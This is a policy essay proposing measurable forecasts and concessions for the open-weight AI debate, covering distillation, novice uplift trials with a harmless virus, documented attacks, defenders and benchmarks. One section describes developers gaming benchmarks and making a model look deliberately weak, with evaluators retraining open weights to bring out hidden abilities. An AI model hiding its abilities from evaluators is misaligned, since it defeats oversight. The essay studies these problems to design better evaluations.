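Each person's two possible estimates, weighted by probability, must average to their present one. For Ann, (0.60 × 24%) + (0.40 × 14%) = 20%. If they didn't, she would already expect to change her mind in one direction and should do so now. Using the average of their chances of a "yes", 37.5%, the expected gap after the trial is (0.375 × 18) + (0.625 × 13.9), or about 15.4 points, so the question should close about a fifth of the gap on average.

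Real disagreements have been much harder to resolve. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something similarly bad, by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. One of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. The groups agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity.

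This suggests that one good test may not end the argument about open weights. But the study was about extinction by 2100, a question only distantly related to any result that could arrive by 2030. A trial with novices bears much more directly on the claim that models help novices make a virus, so it should change people's views on that claim more.

Amodei and Lambert already disagree about distillation. If Amodei is right, Chinese open-weight models should fall behind once the US stops distillation, but Lambert thinks such limits won't be decisive. A rule against large-scale distillation would test both views, provided the two agreed beforehand on how to measure the result.

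### Six draft commitments

The six commitments below are proposals that nobody on either side has agreed to. The probabilities are placeholders that signatories would replace with their own. The first three commitments are for the restriction side.

| | Capability lag | Measured uplift | Documented attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | If the US has a rule in force against large-scale distillation by the end of 2027, open-weight models will fall further behind | An open-weight model without safeguards greatly helps novices to make a harmless virus | Criminals use open-weight models to build attacks they could not simply copy |
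| Threshold | A lag of at least 12 months | A success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than with the internet alone | Ten organisations breached through flaws for which no attack code was public |
| Measure | Epoch AI's cyber index, which showed 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 | A randomised trial with about 140 people in each group | Cases supported by server logs, seized machines or testimony |
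| Date | One year after the rule takes effect | 31 December 2028 | Attacks during 2027, documented by the end of 2028 |
| Judge | Epoch AI | A laboratory team that both sides accept | Three investigators, one named by each side and the third by those two |
| Probability | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Concession if it fails | Stop citing distillation as the main reason open-weight models keep up | Stop citing novices with viruses as a reason to withhold models no more capable than the one tested | Stop citing models of GLM-5.3's level as a present danger |

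The other three are for the open side.

| | Benefit to defenders | Concentration after a restriction | Time gained by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Open weights help software maintainers more than closed models alone do | If China's final export rules stop the release of three leading models by the end of 2027, the market will become more concentrated | Other developers soon release the weights of models as capable as those withheld |
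| Threshold | At most two-thirds as many exploitable flaws | A gain in the top three developers' share at least 10 points larger than in the previous two years | Mythos Preview's results on finding flaws, building exploits and multi-stage attacks |
| Measure | Tests of 100 open-source projects, with half chosen at random to receive an open-weight model and the rest using closed models only | Spending on AI models outside China | The same tests with the same harness for both models |
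| Date | 30 June 2028 | Two years after the third refusal | 30 April 2027 |
| Judge | UK AI Security Institute | A panel of competition economists | UK AI Security Institute |
| Probability | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Concession if it fails | Stop arguing that defenders need open weights, and accept a head start for them before release | Stop citing concentrated power as an objection to similar restrictions | Accept that withholding a model can gain more than a year |

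These drafts depend on breaches and trials, which can produce a result within a few years because they happen often enough or can be arranged. None depends on a mass-casualty attack. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. But most of that expected toll comes from a small chance of catastrophe, so most years would pass without one even if the estimate were right.

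NTIA wanted a threshold for each of its indicators but never set one. These drafts include both a threshold and a consequence. The concessions are narrow because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten, so giving up a whole position after one failure would be an overreaction. If each side's probabilities are right and the three results are independent, the restriction side would lose all three about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.40 × 0.30) and the open side would lose all three 2.4% of the time. A side that did lose all three would have good reason to reconsider much more than the individual arguments.

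Each side should also state probabilities for the other side's predictions. If both sides give 80% to the prediction about withholding, its outcome won't show which side understands the subject better, though the open side would still have to make its concession if the prediction failed.

The test of defenders applies the idea of marginal risk to benefits. Maintainers in the comparison group can use any closed model, so the difference between the groups measures what open weights add. Finding enough flaws should be feasible, since Z.ai and its partners found an average of about nine per project with GLM-5.3. Turning them into working attacks could cost as much as Epoch AI's browser experiments, so evaluators may have to test only a sample of the flaws.

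The distillation draft would test Amodei better if the lag didn't grow than if it did. Lambert already expects closed developers to pull ahead because they have more money and learn from many users, so if the lag grew to 12 months, he could attribute the growth to those advantages. Amodei would have no such explanation for a lag that didn't grow.

### One trial, two results

The uplift commitment builds on Active Site's 2025 trial, in which about 5% to 7% of novices completed the core tasks. If 5% succeed with the internet alone, a trial needs about 280 people, 140 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, compared with the 153 people in Active Site's trial.

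The prediction succeeds if the measured gain is at least 10 points and the 95% interval excludes zero. It fails if the whole interval is below 10 points. Any other result is too uncertain to count, so the forecast is void unless someone pays for a larger trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and model | Gain, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possible result | 7 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 15 points (7 to 23) | Prediction succeeds |
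| Second possible result | 7 of 140 | 9 of 140 | 1 point (−4 to 7) | Prediction fails |

Ann and Bob gave the prediction 60% and 15%. After the first result, a "yes", Ann's Brier score is 0.16 and Bob's is 0.72. That result was four times as likely under Ann's forecast as under Bob's (0.60/0.15), so someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should now give Ann an 80% chance. Ann has nothing to concede. Bob signed no concession on this question, but he said beforehand that a "yes" would raise his estimate of the yearly risk from 1% to 6%, and others can hold him to that. He might still oppose restrictions, for example because he thinks screening DNA orders would do more good.

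After the second result, Ann scores 0.36 and Bob 0.02. The evidence favours Bob by 0.85/0.40, or about 2 to 1, so the undecided person should give him a 68% chance of being right. Ann must stop arguing against the release of models of this capability on the grounds that they help novices. She can still argue that they help trained biologists or hackers, because the trial tested neither. She can also make the same prediction about a more capable model if she signs a new commitment with a new date.

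The middle case could be common. If the true gain is exactly 10 points, about half of all such trials will measure less than that, and most of those will end without a verdict. A larger trial would reduce this problem but cost more, and neither side has an obvious reason to pay for it. A government or a foundation that funds both sides would be a better sponsor.

### Tracing an attack to a model

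The commitment on documented attacks is the hardest to judge. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities for moderation. A hacker would have the same privacy and may also use several models.

Investigators still have some ways to find out whether an attacker used an open-weight model. Many attackers will have to rent access to the largest models from a hosting company, which may keep records. Police sometimes seize a suspect's computer with the model and the conversations still on it. Members of a group may also describe what it did. Juelich learned how Boko Haram used AI by interviewing former members in 2025 and 2026, and they said the group had begun years earlier. Because evidence can take years to appear, the draft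 gives investigators until the end of 2028 for attacks in 2027.

The judges could start from an existing tracker. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reports that the group Tech Against Terrorism has built one with more than 30 public cases of terrorists and violent extremists using AI. For the judges to use it, each entry would have to record which model was used, whether its weights were open, and the evidence for both.

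The restriction side can allow for the difficulty of tracing breaches by forecasting documented cases rather than all cases, as the draft does. If it thinks investigators will trace only one breach in ten, ten documented cases imply about a hundred real ones, and it can lower its probability if it doubts there will be that many. It can't then blame poor tracing if the forecast fails. This works for frequent crimes, but not for a single catastrophic attack by someone who ran a model offline and was never caught. In that case, a judge would have to leave the model's role unresolved, perhaps permanently.

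### Evidence that has to stay secret

Some of the evidence is classified, and some would help an attacker if published. A laboratory trial can avoid much of this problem by using a harmless virus, and evaluators can publish a model's score without publishing the method that produced it. Government institutes can also put people with security clearance on a panel and announce only the verdict.

A forecaster with a dangerous document can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but a judge who is later shown the document can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't been changed. This proves that the forecaster had the evidence on the stated date, but not that the evidence is any good, so a trusted opponent should also read it, as 1a3orn suggested in 2023.

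The US government could also have insurers price severe AI risks, as Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. It could then publish the price without the scenario behind it. The public would still have to trust the people who had read the scenario, as it must with any verdict based wholly on secret evidence. A side that expects to depend on such evidence should not put it in a public commitment.

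### Benchmarks that developers can influence

Lambert thinks Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than their closed American competitors, partly because good scores attract money and users. He also thinks closed models are often more useful than open ones with the same score. If so, published scores make the capability lag look shorter than it is. In the drafts, this understatement would hurt the restriction side on distillation and help the open side on withholding.

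Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing new tasks after a model's release and keeping them private. They also have to guard against the opposite kind of gaming, since a developer facing restrictions would like its model to look weak. If the weights are open, evaluators can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But private tasks leak, and evaluators may have less money for training than a serious attacker.

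The choice of test matters as much as its secrecy. Tech Against Terrorism also built a benchmark that gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, and open models without safeguards complied with almost every request. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center says the benchmark aims to compare how willing models are to help and how much operational uplift they give. But single prompts, without human participants or an internet-only comparison group, can't show what a person could do with the answers. The uplift commitment therefore relies on a trial with people, which would be much harder for a developer to game.

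### Commitments without a spokesman

No one can make commitments on behalf of everyone who favors open weights or everyone who favors restrictions. The signatories of the July 2026 letter have different interests, and individuals don't always fit the labels. Elizabeth Seger, the first author of the 2023 policy paper on withholding highly capable models, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* combines its estimate of 100,000 deaths a year with the view that open-weight models could reduce larger risks by speeding up safety research. No accepted authority can settle these differences either, since *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release weights.

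Named people and organisations can sign the commitments instead. Amodei could sign the one on distillation, Saxe the one on defenders, and Lambert the one on withholding. Each would be bound only by what he signed. If a prominent advocate refused to sign any commitment, readers could ask which result would change that person's mind.

Signatures can't stop a side from replacing a loser with someone who never signed, and this problem has no good solution. Nor can anyone force a person to stop using an argument. But a developer can at least promise to accept a real consequence if it loses, such as withholding or releasing a particular model. Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic could all make such promises, and outsiders could see whether they kept them.
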